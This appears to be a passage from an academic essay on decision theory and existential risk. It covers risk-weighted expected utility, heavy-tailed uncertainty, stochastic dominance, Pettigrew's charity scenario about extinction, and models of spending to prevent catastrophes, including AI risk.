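Whoever builds a scenario with a short list of outcomes chooses the best and worst that can happen. In Pettigrew's scenario, nothing can be worse than −10^19. Real uncertainty includes outcomes beyond such limits, and these can change the verdict even if they are very improbable. A short list also leaves out everything that the choice doesn't affect, such as the lives of people in the past. Including those lives can force people with very different attitudes to risk to make the same choice.

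### The dismal theorem

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme outcomes lose probability so slowly that they can dominate its average. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that our uncertainty about climate change may have such a tail, and that the expected loss could then exceed any finite number. He called this result the dismal theorem. In a simplified form, the argument has four steps:

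1. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a quantity called climate sensitivity. Scientists can't run the experiment many times, so they have to estimate both its likely value and the spread of possible values from limited evidence.
2. Having to estimate the spread makes extreme values much more probable. On a bell curve with a known spread, the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 10^23. If the spread comes from only eleven observations, the true spread may be larger than it looks, and the chance rises to roughly one in a million. The tail now shrinks as a power of the distance from the average, which is much slower than exponentially.
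3. Warming does damage, and each further increase in warming removes a fixed share of whatever people still have to consume.
4. Losses hurt more when people have less, so utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The loss therefore grows exponentially with warming, while its probability shrinks only as a power. Their product keeps growing, and the expected loss is infinite.

Suppose damage of severity x reduces consumption to e^(−x) times today's level, utility is −1 divided by consumption, and the probability of damage more severe than x is 1/(1 + x)³. Damage beyond x = 20 is then about one-seventh as likely as damage beyond x = 10, but the utility loss at x = 20 is about 22,000 times as large as at x = 10.

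The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition is hard to accept because it implies that a society should give up almost everything it has to remove any chance, however small, of ending up with nothing, and no government treats the risk of an asteroid impact that way.

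Weitzman had himself put a floor under consumption in his model, which keeps the expected loss finite. But the result then depends heavily on where the floor is. In the example above, halving consumption for certain would cost 1 unit of utility, and the median outcome costs about 0.3. The expected loss varies as follows:

| Lowest possible consumption | Chance of reaching it | Expected loss of utility |
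|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of today's | 1 in 180 | 1.8 |
| 1/10,000 of today's | 1 in 1,060 | 15 |
| 1/1,000,000 of today's | 1 in 3,250 | 398 |

Lowering the floor on consumption from a hundredth to a millionth of today's level makes reaching it about 18 times less likely, but multiplies the expected loss by more than 200. Nordhaus's objection therefore avoids an infinite expected loss, but the result may still depend on the most extreme outcomes.

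Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, points out that the option with the greatest expected utility may not be the one likely to turn out best, because a small chance of disaster can be the most important consideration. He argues that we need to make a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be to know whether this is true of climate change. The table supports his argument. Better climate models could improve our estimate of the chance of reaching the floor, but we can't use them to work out how much worse the collapse of civilisation would be than losing half our income.

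### Heavy tails under REU

Risk aversion makes heavy tails of good outcomes much less important, but not heavy tails of bad ones. Suppose the chance of an outcome worth more than u falls as u^(−a), so a smaller a means a heavier tail. Under expected utility, the good outcomes contribute the integral of u^(−a), which is finite only if a is greater than 1. REU with R(x) = x^k raises each of these chances to the power k, so the contribution becomes the integral of u^(−ak), which is finite if ak is greater than 1.

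REU multiplies the chance of an improbable loss by only about k, as it did for the long miserable future. If the chance of losing more than u is u^(−a), REU gives that chance a weight of about k × u^(−a) when u is large. The total weighted loss is therefore finite only if a is greater than 1, however risk-averse the chooser is.

The St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle in decision theory, has a tail with a = 1. It pays 2 with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value should pay any finite price to play. Under REU, the game is worth about 4.4 at k = 1.5 and exactly 3 at k = 2. But if someone with either value of k had to pay out the winnings, they should give up any finite sum to avoid playing.

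Suppose that humanity's future has tails with a = 1 in both directions. Its expected value is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. For any k above 1, REU makes the future worth minus infinity, so certain extinction would be better than any option that leaves a chance of survival. REU couldn't rank Pettigrew's two charities, because both leave a chance of survival and so would be worth minus infinity. We would struggle to rule out tails like these by observation, because the chance of exceeding 1,000 is about 1 in 500 if a = 0.9 and 1 in 2,000 if a = 1.1, and humanity has only one history to learn from.

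One way to avoid infinite totals is to say that value has limits, because a finite amount of matter and time can support only so much happiness or misery. The asymmetry remains even then. The table below covers a gamble in which the chance of winning at least u is 1/u, for u from 1 up to a limit, and its mirror image, in which the same amounts are losses.

| | Expected utility | REU (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
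| Gains up to 10^19 | 45 | 3.0 |
| Gains up to 10^22 | 52 | 3.0 |
| Losses up to 10^19 | −45 | −66 |
| Losses up to 10^22 | −52 | −77 |

Making the best outcome a thousand times better adds almost nothing for the risk-averse chooser, while making the worst outcome a thousand times worse still matters. Someone who uses REU to make a choice about humanity's future therefore needs a careful estimate of how bad the worst outcome could be, but hardly needs one for the best outcome.

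### Stochastic dominance

Some choices don't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) gives the example of two tickets for a coin toss, one that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $2 on tails. The second ticket pays less if the coin lands heads, but it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning at least $2. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one level. Both expected utility and REU require people to prefer the dominant option.

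Most interesting choices have no dominant option. In another of Tarsney's examples, Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can choose 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and a 90% chance of none. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 150 years, but the safe option gives him a better chance of at least 100 years. Under REU, he should take the safe option if his k is above about 1.18.

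Tarsney then adds a box that will give Methuselah a random number of extra happy or unhappy years, whichever option he chooses. The number comes from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. With the box, the gamble stochastically dominates the safe option, so Methuselah should take the gamble whatever his value of k.

The gamble gives him a better chance than the safe option of reaching any given total number of years. Compared with the safe option, it has a 10% chance of giving him 1,400 more years and a 90% chance of giving him 100 fewer. It gets him to a target he would otherwise miss if he wins and the box would have left him less than 1,400 years short. It makes him miss a target he would otherwise reach if he loses and the box would have put him less than 100 years above it. If the box were equally likely to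 produce any number in this range, the ratio of these two probabilities would be 0.1 × 1,400 to 0.9 × 100, or about 1.56 to 1. The box's probabilities vary by a factor of at most 1.16 over any 1,500-year stretch, which is too little to cancel the gamble's advantage at any target.

### How background uncertainty makes people agree

The box is an example of background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about value that the choice doesn't affect. Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value becomes stochastically dominant if the background uncertainty is spread out enough and its tails fall no faster than exponentially. A bell curve doesn't meet the second condition, because its tails fall faster than exponentially.

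In one of his numerical cases, an agent can do nothing or take an action that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. The agent is 95% sure that the background value lies between −500 and 500 lives, again with a Laplace distribution. The action has the higher expected value if p is above 0.25 and is stochastically dominant if p is above about 0.2523. So people have almost no room to disagree because of their attitudes to risk.

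If the action might save 2,000 lives instead of two, it has the higher expected value once p is above 0.00025, but it becomes dominant only at about 0.003, 12 times as high. Dominance is harder to achieve when an option's advantage depends on a small chance of an enormous payoff. A long shot can't dominate saving s lives for certain if its chance of success is below roughly s divided by the interquartile range of the background value (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). With ten lives and a range of a billion, the limit is about 1 in 100 million, however large the payoff.

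Heavier tails change these results little. When Tarsney repeats the two cases with a Cauchy distribution (a = 1), the thresholds are about 0.26 and 0.0095. With this background, the expected value of every option is undefined, and REU assigns every option a value of minus infinity for any k above 1. Stochastic dominance still ranks the options because it compares probabilities rather than averages.

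Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the world has a lot of background uncertainty. About 10^11 people have lived, along with an unknown number of animals, and nobody can say how good most of those lives were. We know even less about life on other planets. He puts the interquartile range of this uncertainty at a minimum of a billion human lives, and perhaps far more.

Tarsney argues that beings in distant galaxies can affect whether someone should take a risk here, though this may seem absurd. Methuselah's box is just as unaffected by the choice, and yet it clearly matters. Without the box, Methuselah can defend the safe option because it guarantees him 100 years. The box removes that guarantee, and the gamble then gives him a better chance of reaching 100 years or any other total he might aim for.

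A more serious difficulty is that the result needs an unbounded background. If the background value can't fall below some minimum, a risky action can still push the total below it, while doing nothing can't, so the risky action isn't dominant. Limiting value to avoid infinite expectations therefore also removes strict dominance. Tarsney is inclined to say we should never give such extreme totals a probability of exactly zero. Even if we do, the exception covers only a tiny part of the range when the background is widely spread. A moderately risk-averse person who uses REU should still take almost any ordinary gamble with a higher expected value, though someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome shouldn't.

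### Does this settle choices about extinction?

Tarsney's result requires the background value to be independent of both the agent's choice and its outcome. In a choice about extinction, this excludes most of the value that humans might create, because that value depends on humanity surviving. It also excludes the outcomes of people's future choices, which are one of the sources of background value Tarsney relies on. The remaining background value comes mainly from the past and from whatever life exists elsewhere.

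In Pettigrew's scenario, a gift to the Happy Future Fund adds a hundred times as much to the chance of the long happy future as to the chance of the long miserable one, and each of these futures is about 10^19 units away from extinction. If the background uncertainty has a Laplace distribution, the gift is dominant when its probability curve changes by a factor of less than 100 over 10^19 units. That requires an interquartile range of about 3 × 10^18 units, nearly a third of the value of the long happy future. Every donor should then choose the Happy Future Fund, however risk-averse they are. A donor with k = 1.5 should switch to it at a smaller range, about 5 × 10^16 units.

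Tarsney's minimum of a billion lives is at most about 7 × 10^10 units, roughly a millionth of even the smaller figure. His examples of long shots make dominance look easier than this because they include a small chance of an astronomical gain but no bad outcomes. If we remove the long miserable future from Pettigrew's scenario, a range of about a billion units is enough for a gift to the Happy Future Fund to dominate saving a hundred children. The 1 in 10 million chance of misery makes the required range about three billion times larger.

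A donor who counts animals may still have enough background uncertainty. Tarsney cites estimates that imply more than 10^21 vertebrates have lived so far. If the interquartile range for the value of an average vertebrate life is about one day of the best human life, the range for their total value is about 3 × 10^18 units. But this donor should also count the animals in humanity's possible futures. Those animals could make the futures much better or worse, and so again raise the amount of background uncertainty the donor needs.

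It is also doubtful that the background is independent. We are unsure which creatures are conscious and how much their pleasures and pains matter, and the answers affect the value of both past and future lives. Whatever might lead humanity to a miserable future could also have led civilisations elsewhere to one. If the long miserable future is likely only when the rest of the universe is also very bad, a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the very worst totals, so it isn't dominant.

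Background uncertainty is therefore a good reason to set aside risk aversion in ordinary choices about saving lives. It is a good reason to do so in the choice between the two charities only if the donor counts an enormous amount of value beyond human history and treats that value as independent of humanity's fate.

### Many gambles instead of one

People can also nearly agree about a long series of gambles, as with Buchak's hundred coin tosses. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, which together have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss.

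Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* shows that REU fits these preferences. If k = 2 and every dollar is worth the same to him, a single bet is worth −$25, while a hundred bets together are worth about $4,005, or $40 each, not far below the expected gain of $50 each. A series of two is still worth −$12.50, but he should accept any series of three or more.

Thoma thinks this success creates a problem for REU. If people judge all the small gambles of a lifetime as a single plan and stick to it, as many critics of expected utility recommend, then under REU they should accept nearly all the small gambles they would accept under expected utility. The colleague's refusal then no longer looks rational, although REU was meant to justify such choices. A defender of REU could allow people to consider each gamble separately, but the theory's advice would then depend on how they happened to frame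 their choices, and k would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

Zhao applies similar reasoning to moral decisions in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. He argues that when people consider the larger series each decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer that we always choose the option with the highest expected value. The argument works well for a charity that funds hundreds of separate health projects, since some will succeed where others fail.

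It works much less well for human extinction, because a long series reduces risk only if the gambles are largely independent. If a single coin toss decided all hundred of the colleague's bets, he would have an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. At k = 2 this is worth −$2,500, so he should refuse the whole series. Gifts to the Happy Future Fund are like these linked bets. Humanity will have only one future, however many donors contribute and however often, so good outcomes elsewhere in the series can't offset a bad one.

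## What changes when actions differ in how well they work?

In the four-future scenario, both charities have the same effect on the probability of extinction, and the donor's only other option is to keep the money. Making the effects unequal wouldn't change which charity is better, because at k = 1.5 one does harm and the other does good, however small its effect.

Effectiveness starts to matter when the donor could use the money for something else. If the same sum would save a hundred children, which is worth about 7,000 units, a donor with k = 1.5 should save them unless a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 130 million. A risk-neutral donor should save the children unless a gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers that probability by at least 1 in 14 billion.

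### Working directly against miserable futures

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that a donor who fears a long miserable future could instead fund work against its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or the persistence of factory farming, war and poverty. They point out that, for any given cut in the probability of misery, it is better to move that probability to the middling or happy futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. The first option stochastically dominates the second because the middling and happy futures are both better than extinction.

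The donor still needs to know how much the direct work would have to lower the probability of the long miserable future to be worth as much as a gift to the Quiet End Foundation. The gift lowers that probability by about 1.01 × 10^-12 and is worth 8.9 million units at k = 1.5. Moving a probability d from the miserable future to the middling one is worth about 1.5 × d × 10^19 units. The two are equal in value when d is about 5.9 × 10^-13, or roughly six-tenths of the reduction from the gift.

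Direct work needs a smaller cut than the Quiet End Foundation because it doesn't destroy any good futures. At k = 1.5, the loss of the happy and middling futures cancels about 40% of what the foundation gains by preventing misery. A more risk-averse donor cares less about that loss, so direct work needs about 87% of the foundation's cut at k = 1.7 and 90% at k = 2, though the figure never reaches 100%.

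The foundation has to move 10^-5 of probability into extinction to get its result. Direct work gets the same result by moving about 17 million times less. Direct work can therefore be the better choice even if it is far weaker at changing the future, provided that it changes the right part.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider the reply that threats of this kind are hard to eliminate because they may eventually return, whereas extinction is permanent. The reply has some force, since a campaign against totalitarianism today may do nothing about a tyranny that arises in a million years. But the campaign doesn't need to cover every such threat. The Quiet End Foundation changes the risk of extinction this century by a thousandth of its size. If the direct work could permanently remove a thousandth of the threats that arise this century, it would match the foundation as long as those threats made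 up at least 0.6% of the total probability of long misery. Someone who thinks this century matters much more than most for humanity's future should easily accept that.

### The side effects of hastening extinction

Pettigrew stipulates that the Quiet End Foundation works towards peaceful and painless human extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that any real organisation could do this. Most people want children, or sex that can lead to them, and even Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects to fail, because success would require everyone to comply and nobody to conceive by accident. That leaves violent or reckless methods, such as burning fossil fuels to set off catastrophic climate change, building weapons for a future war between great powers, or rushing the development of advanced AI.

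All of these could also make a long, miserable future more likely. For example, a war that doesn't kill everyone still causes suffering and damages the cooperation people need to improve the world, and AI that doesn't kill humanity might still disempower it.

At k = 1.5, a side effect that raises the probability of long misery by 5.9 × 10^-13 cancels the foundation's whole gain. The gift would still lower the probability of misery overall, by about 4.2 × 10^-13, but that would only make up for the good futures it destroys. Since the gift adds 10^-5 to the probability of extinction, one extra case of long misery for every 17 million extra cases of extinction is enough to cancel the gain.

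This could easily happen with a war. Suppose the foundation can raise the risk of extinction only by making a particular kind of war more likely, and that one such war in ten kills everyone while the other nine leave survivors. If those survivors are just 6.5% more likely than other people to end up in a long miserable future, the foundation's gain disappears. If only one war in a hundred kills everyone, an increase of 0.6% is enough. It is hard to believe that the increase would be so small for the survivors of a war designed to exterminate humanity.

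The Happy Future Fund could have the opposite side effect. Preventing a great-power war, for example, lowers the risk of extinction and probably also makes the futures in which humanity survives less grim. If the foundation's methods add 5.9 × 10^-13 to the probability of misery and the fund's methods subtract the same amount, the two charities are equally good. Pettigrew tested a version in which gifts also improve the future, but he assumed both charities would improve it equally. That assumption is questionable because people who try to end humanity and people who try to preserve it would probably have opposite effects on the quality of whatever future there is.

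This is an objection to Pettigrew's premise that a moderately risk-averse person in our actual situation should support the Quiet End Foundation. It doesn't affect his calculation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the options, but they deny that those are the options.

### Waiting as an option

A donor could also put off the decision. Longtermists often say that delaying extinction gives people time to learn how good the future would be, and to develop the ability to prevent terrible outcomes elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that REU can undermine the second reason.

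The example has two planets, ours and one nearby. There is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias, each worth −100, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias, each worth 100. An extinct planet is worth 0. At k = 2, the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity should prefer extinction to taking it.

Humanity can go extinct now, leaving the other planet to its gamble, or wait for a technology that might allow it to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there. The technology has a 50% chance of being feasible, and humanity will go extinct afterwards in any case. Waiting has three possible results:

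- a 15% chance that the other planet is out of reach and becomes a dystopia
- a 50% chance that humanity reaches it and no civilisation develops there
- a 35% chance that it is out of reach and becomes a utopia

Waiting is worth −15.5, much less than the −2 for going extinct now. Yet waiting does no harm in itself and only gives humanity an even chance of replacing a gamble worth −2 with a certain 0. A coin toss between results worth −2 and 0 is therefore worth less than either of them, because REU weights outcomes by rank. Adding a middling outcome halves the chance of utopia from 70% to 35%, which divides its weight by four, while the weight of dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28.

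Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good reason to abandon REU. But it means that a risk-averse argument for extinction differs from one based on preventing suffering. Someone who aims to prevent suffering has a reason to keep humanity alive so that it can help elsewhere, while a donor who follows REU may have to regard the same chance to help as a drawback.

### Where the probability removed from extinction goes

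An action that prevents extinction has to make some other future more likely. Pettigrew assumes that the other futures gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were. The two extreme futures gain very little, but those small gains account for most of the result under both rules.

| Where the 10^-5 goes | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| To all surviving futures in proportion | 1,001 million | −8.9 million |
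| A tenth of the proportional share to each extreme future, the rest to the middling future | 101 million | +0.5 million |
| All to the middling future | 1.0 million | +1.5 million |

If all the probability goes to the middling future, preventing extinction is better at every k, because the gift replaces a worse outcome with a better one. But the expected gain falls from about a billion units to a million, so the gift is worth as much as saving about 14,000 children rather than more than 14 million. The earlier assumption about where the probability goes therefore makes the charity look so valuable to a risk-neutral donor and also makes it look harmful to a risk-averse one.

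In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo argues that the proportional assumption is wrong. A typical longtermist calculation multiplies the reduction in extinction risk per dollar by the expected value of the future. If a dollar reduces the risk by 2.17 × 10^-13 and the expected future contains 1.40 × 10^52 lives, the result is about 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar. Grilo objects that the only obvious effect of preventing extinction is to make futures with almost no value less likely. He expects most of the probability taken from those futures to go to "nearby worlds" that are slightly better, and hardly any to the astronomically good ones.

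He compares this to a pen that goes missing from a desk for ten minutes. The pen is probably still in the house, and nobody would think it equally likely to be anywhere within the 180 million kilometres light could have travelled in that time. Likewise, if the last human would have died in 2049, the nearest alternative is that the last human dies in 2050.

To illustrate how quickly the effect might fade, Grilo supposes that it shrinks exponentially with the number of lives in the future. The effect on a future of 10^52 lives is then practically zero. But this formula shrinks the effect too fast, because it also makes the effect practically zero for a future of only 80 million lives, which is about what he estimates one more year of human history is worth. A slower decline could leave the best futures with a large share of the value, and he offers no evidence for one rate over another. He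 says the exact shape of the distribution isn't important to his argument.

He anticipates the reply that reducing existential risk must, by definition, increase the long-run value of the future. He seems right to answer that this begs the question, because someone who defines existential risk reduction as having permanent effects still has to show that the projects people fund under that name have such effects.

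A better reply is that futures with similar value can have different causes. If astronomers deflect an asteroid that would have killed everyone in 2040, people carry on much as they would have if it had never been heading for Earth. Their chance of a long happy future is then about the same as in a world without such an asteroid, which supports the proportional assumption. The pen stays near the desk because it has to move through the space in between, but a civilisation doesn't have to pass through a state slightly better than extinction before it can flourish.

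The reply works less well for dangers that people create. If diplomats prevent a nuclear war in 2040, the weapons and the hostility may remain, and a war may still break out in 2060. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations often overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe because they ignore background risk, the other risks that humanity continues to face. If the risk of extinction were 1% in every century, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a billion years would be practically zero.

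The proportional assumption fails if the worlds that a gift saves have worse prospects than other surviving worlds. Background risk alone doesn't refute it, since Pettigrew's probability of 1 in 100,000 for the long happy future can already take that risk into account. At k = 1.5, the donor should support the Happy Future Fund if saved worlds are at most one-seventh as likely as other surviving worlds to reach either of the extreme futures. That is plausible for a world that has only just avoided a nuclear war, but much less plausible for one that has deflected an asteroid.

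Saved worlds could also be more likely than others to be miserable, for instance if a government prevents engineered pandemics through permanent and oppressive surveillance. For a risk-neutral donor, preventing extinction becomes a mistake only if misery is about a hundred times as likely in the saved worlds as in others. For a risk-averse donor with k = 1.5, it is a mistake even if misery is equally likely in both. The risk-neutral donor therefore mainly needs to know whether the saved worlds can flourish, while the risk-averse donor mainly needs to know whether they can go terribly wrong.

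### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, work out why a government should consider its precautions together instead of testing each one separately.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at some future date unless someone prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would reduce it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and at the later date. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, which means that losses hurt more when people have less:

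| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project would cost society 35% of its consumption. Society would pay up to 40% to prevent either catastrophe if the other were going to happen, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But it would pay only 60% to prevent both, because paying for the first project leaves it poorer and makes a further sacrifice hurt more. The second project would then be worth only 33% of what is left, which is less than its 35% cost.

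The same example shows that other catastrophes can make prevention more valuable. If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay just 33% to prevent it. The second catastrophe makes people poorer at the later date, so whatever they can save is worth more to them.

Martin and Pindyck extend this to a model in which catastrophes of various kinds strike at random. They measure society's aversion to low consumption with a parameter η (eta). This differs from k, since η describes how much an extra dollar matters at different levels of wealth, whereas k describes how much weight an outcome gets because of its rank. When η is above 1, their result is that "benefits add, costs multiply". If Bᵢ is the benefit of preventing catastrophe i and Kᵢ is the cost, both measured in terms of utility, the government should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

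(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

Choosing the best project first and then the next best can miss the best combination. Suppose one project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Doing only the first gives a score of 1.33, higher than either of the others alone. Doing all three gives 1.37. Doing only the two smaller projects gives 1.41, the highest score of any combination.

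To show how the rule might work in practice, they apply it to rough estimates for seven catastrophes. The percentages below are shares of consumption:

| Catastrophe | Cost of preventing it | Value at η = 2 | Prevent? | Value at η = 4 | Prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
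| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Every one of these projects is worth more than it costs at both values of η, but the government should reject two of them at η = 2 and three at η = 4. It should reject the climate project only at η = 2 and the bioterrorism project only at η = 4, because a higher η gives more weight to severe losses. A climate catastrophe has an estimated 0.4% chance of happening each year and an average loss of 20% of consumption, while a bioterrorist attack is ten times as likely, with an average loss of about 3%. Martin and Pindyck describe their figures as speculative, especially for terrorism and the mega-virus, so the table is more useful as evidence that the projects interact than as a guide to which ones to fund.

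Small projects can interact in the same way if there are enough of them. If preventing each of many independent catastrophes costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, the government should stop after preventing 17 of them when η = 2 and after 6 when η = 4. This is mainly a problem for governments, because a single donor's gift is too small to make a whole society noticeably poorer.

The four-future scenario contains a different kind of interaction, which donors do need to consider. At k = 1.5, preventing extinction becomes worthwhile for Pettigrew's donor once other work has made the long miserable future about 2.4 times less likely. In Martin and Pindyck's two-catastrophe example, by contrast, success against one danger weakens the case for tackling the other.

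### How much to spend when returns diminish

In the choice between charities, the size of the gift is fixed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should spend on one risk when each extra dollar reduces that risk by less than the one before. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

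How much of that a society should actually spend depends on what the spending achieves. When a society chooses the best share of its income, s, to spend on prevention:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is Parson's *a*, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, then *s* is about 1.8%.

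For his main results, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI over ten years, half of which people could remove. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for the whole decade. It is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and averages more than 8% across simulations with a wide range of assumptions. In most cases it is at least 1%, but it falls to zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

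These percentages look too high by the paper's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by about a third of a percentage point. After adjusting for age and discounting, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The March 2025 version seems to measure the value of life in years and the cost of prevention in ten-year periods, which makes prevention look ten times cheaper than it is.

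The following table varies only how well the spending works, and keeps the risk at 1%. The figure of 15.8% is Jones's, and the others follow from his equation with and without the correction:

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending by Jones's equation | Best yearly spending if the whole decade's cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 11.3% of GDP | 0 |
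| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 90% | 10.5% of GDP | 1.4% of GDP |
| 99% | 6.9% of GDP | 2.2% of GDP |

His equation implies that the best level of spending first rises and then falls as effectiveness increases, because a society that can remove a risk cheaply doesn't need to spend much on it. A large budget is therefore a sign of a danger that is serious and moderately hard to reduce. With the correction, spending on a 1% risk is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove at least about 80% of the removable part of that risk.

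The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% of GDP is the right amount to spend on a 10% risk, and 8.3% on a 5% risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who accepts those estimates can still conclude, as Jones does, that a society should spend several percent of its GDP on the problem, even without counting future generations. Reaching the same conclusion from a 1% risk requires believing that the spending would work much better than he assumes, at least for the first few billion dollars.

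Whether a second danger strengthens or weakens the case for preventing the first depends partly on whether it would kill people or make them poorer. Jones notes that a society could allow for other existential risks by discounting the future more heavily. This lowers the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, because people saved from one cause of death may die from another. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the other catastrophes make people poorer, which raises the value of prevention.

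## Do other simple scenarios pick out the same parameters?

Three other scenarios also reduce catastrophic risk to a few numbers, each for a different choice. The first is about the value of making this century safer when the danger will return in the next one. The second weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction. The third compares making survival more likely with making the future better if humanity survives. None of them includes a future worse than extinction as a separate outcome, so the risk exponent k matters much less than it does for Pettigrew's donor.

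### A danger that returns every century

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, proposed a simple model in which reducing existential risk turns out to be valuable, but not overwhelmingly so. Each century that humanity survives is worth v. Each century also brings the same probability r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

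v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks unchanged. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Surviving the century is therefore worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The project raises the chance of surviving by fr, so its value is

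fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter by the same factor. Risk aversion hardly changes the result. A donor with k = 1.5 would value a small cut at about 0.94fv when r is 20%.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from this model to challenge people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The value of the project can't exceed v, however high the risk is. A project that removes a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

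When the cut is measured in percentage points, a higher risk makes it worth less, which weakens the pessimist's case further. A cut of d is worth d × v/r, so removing 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century's value if the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century's value if the risk is 20%. In the smallest case at the start, a precaution was worth dV, and the baseline probability affected that value only through d. Here a higher baseline probability also lowers V, because the same danger will threaten whatever the precaution saves.

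### Growth, lasting effects and a temporary period of danger

Thorstad considers several ways to raise the value of the project. One is to let later centuries be better than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the project is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square of time, the project is worth fv(2 − r)/r². For a 10% cut in this century's risk, that gives:

| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
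|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth adds little at a risk of 20%, because humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit from it.

Another way is to make the effects last. Removing all risk for the next N centuries adds the value of N centuries. Permanently cutting the risk per century by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. These gains are small for a project that would have to influence events millions of years from now.

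The remaining possibility is that the danger is temporary. On the time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk is high for a few centuries and then falls to a much lower level if humanity survives. Call the length of the dangerous period N and the later risk s. A cut in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

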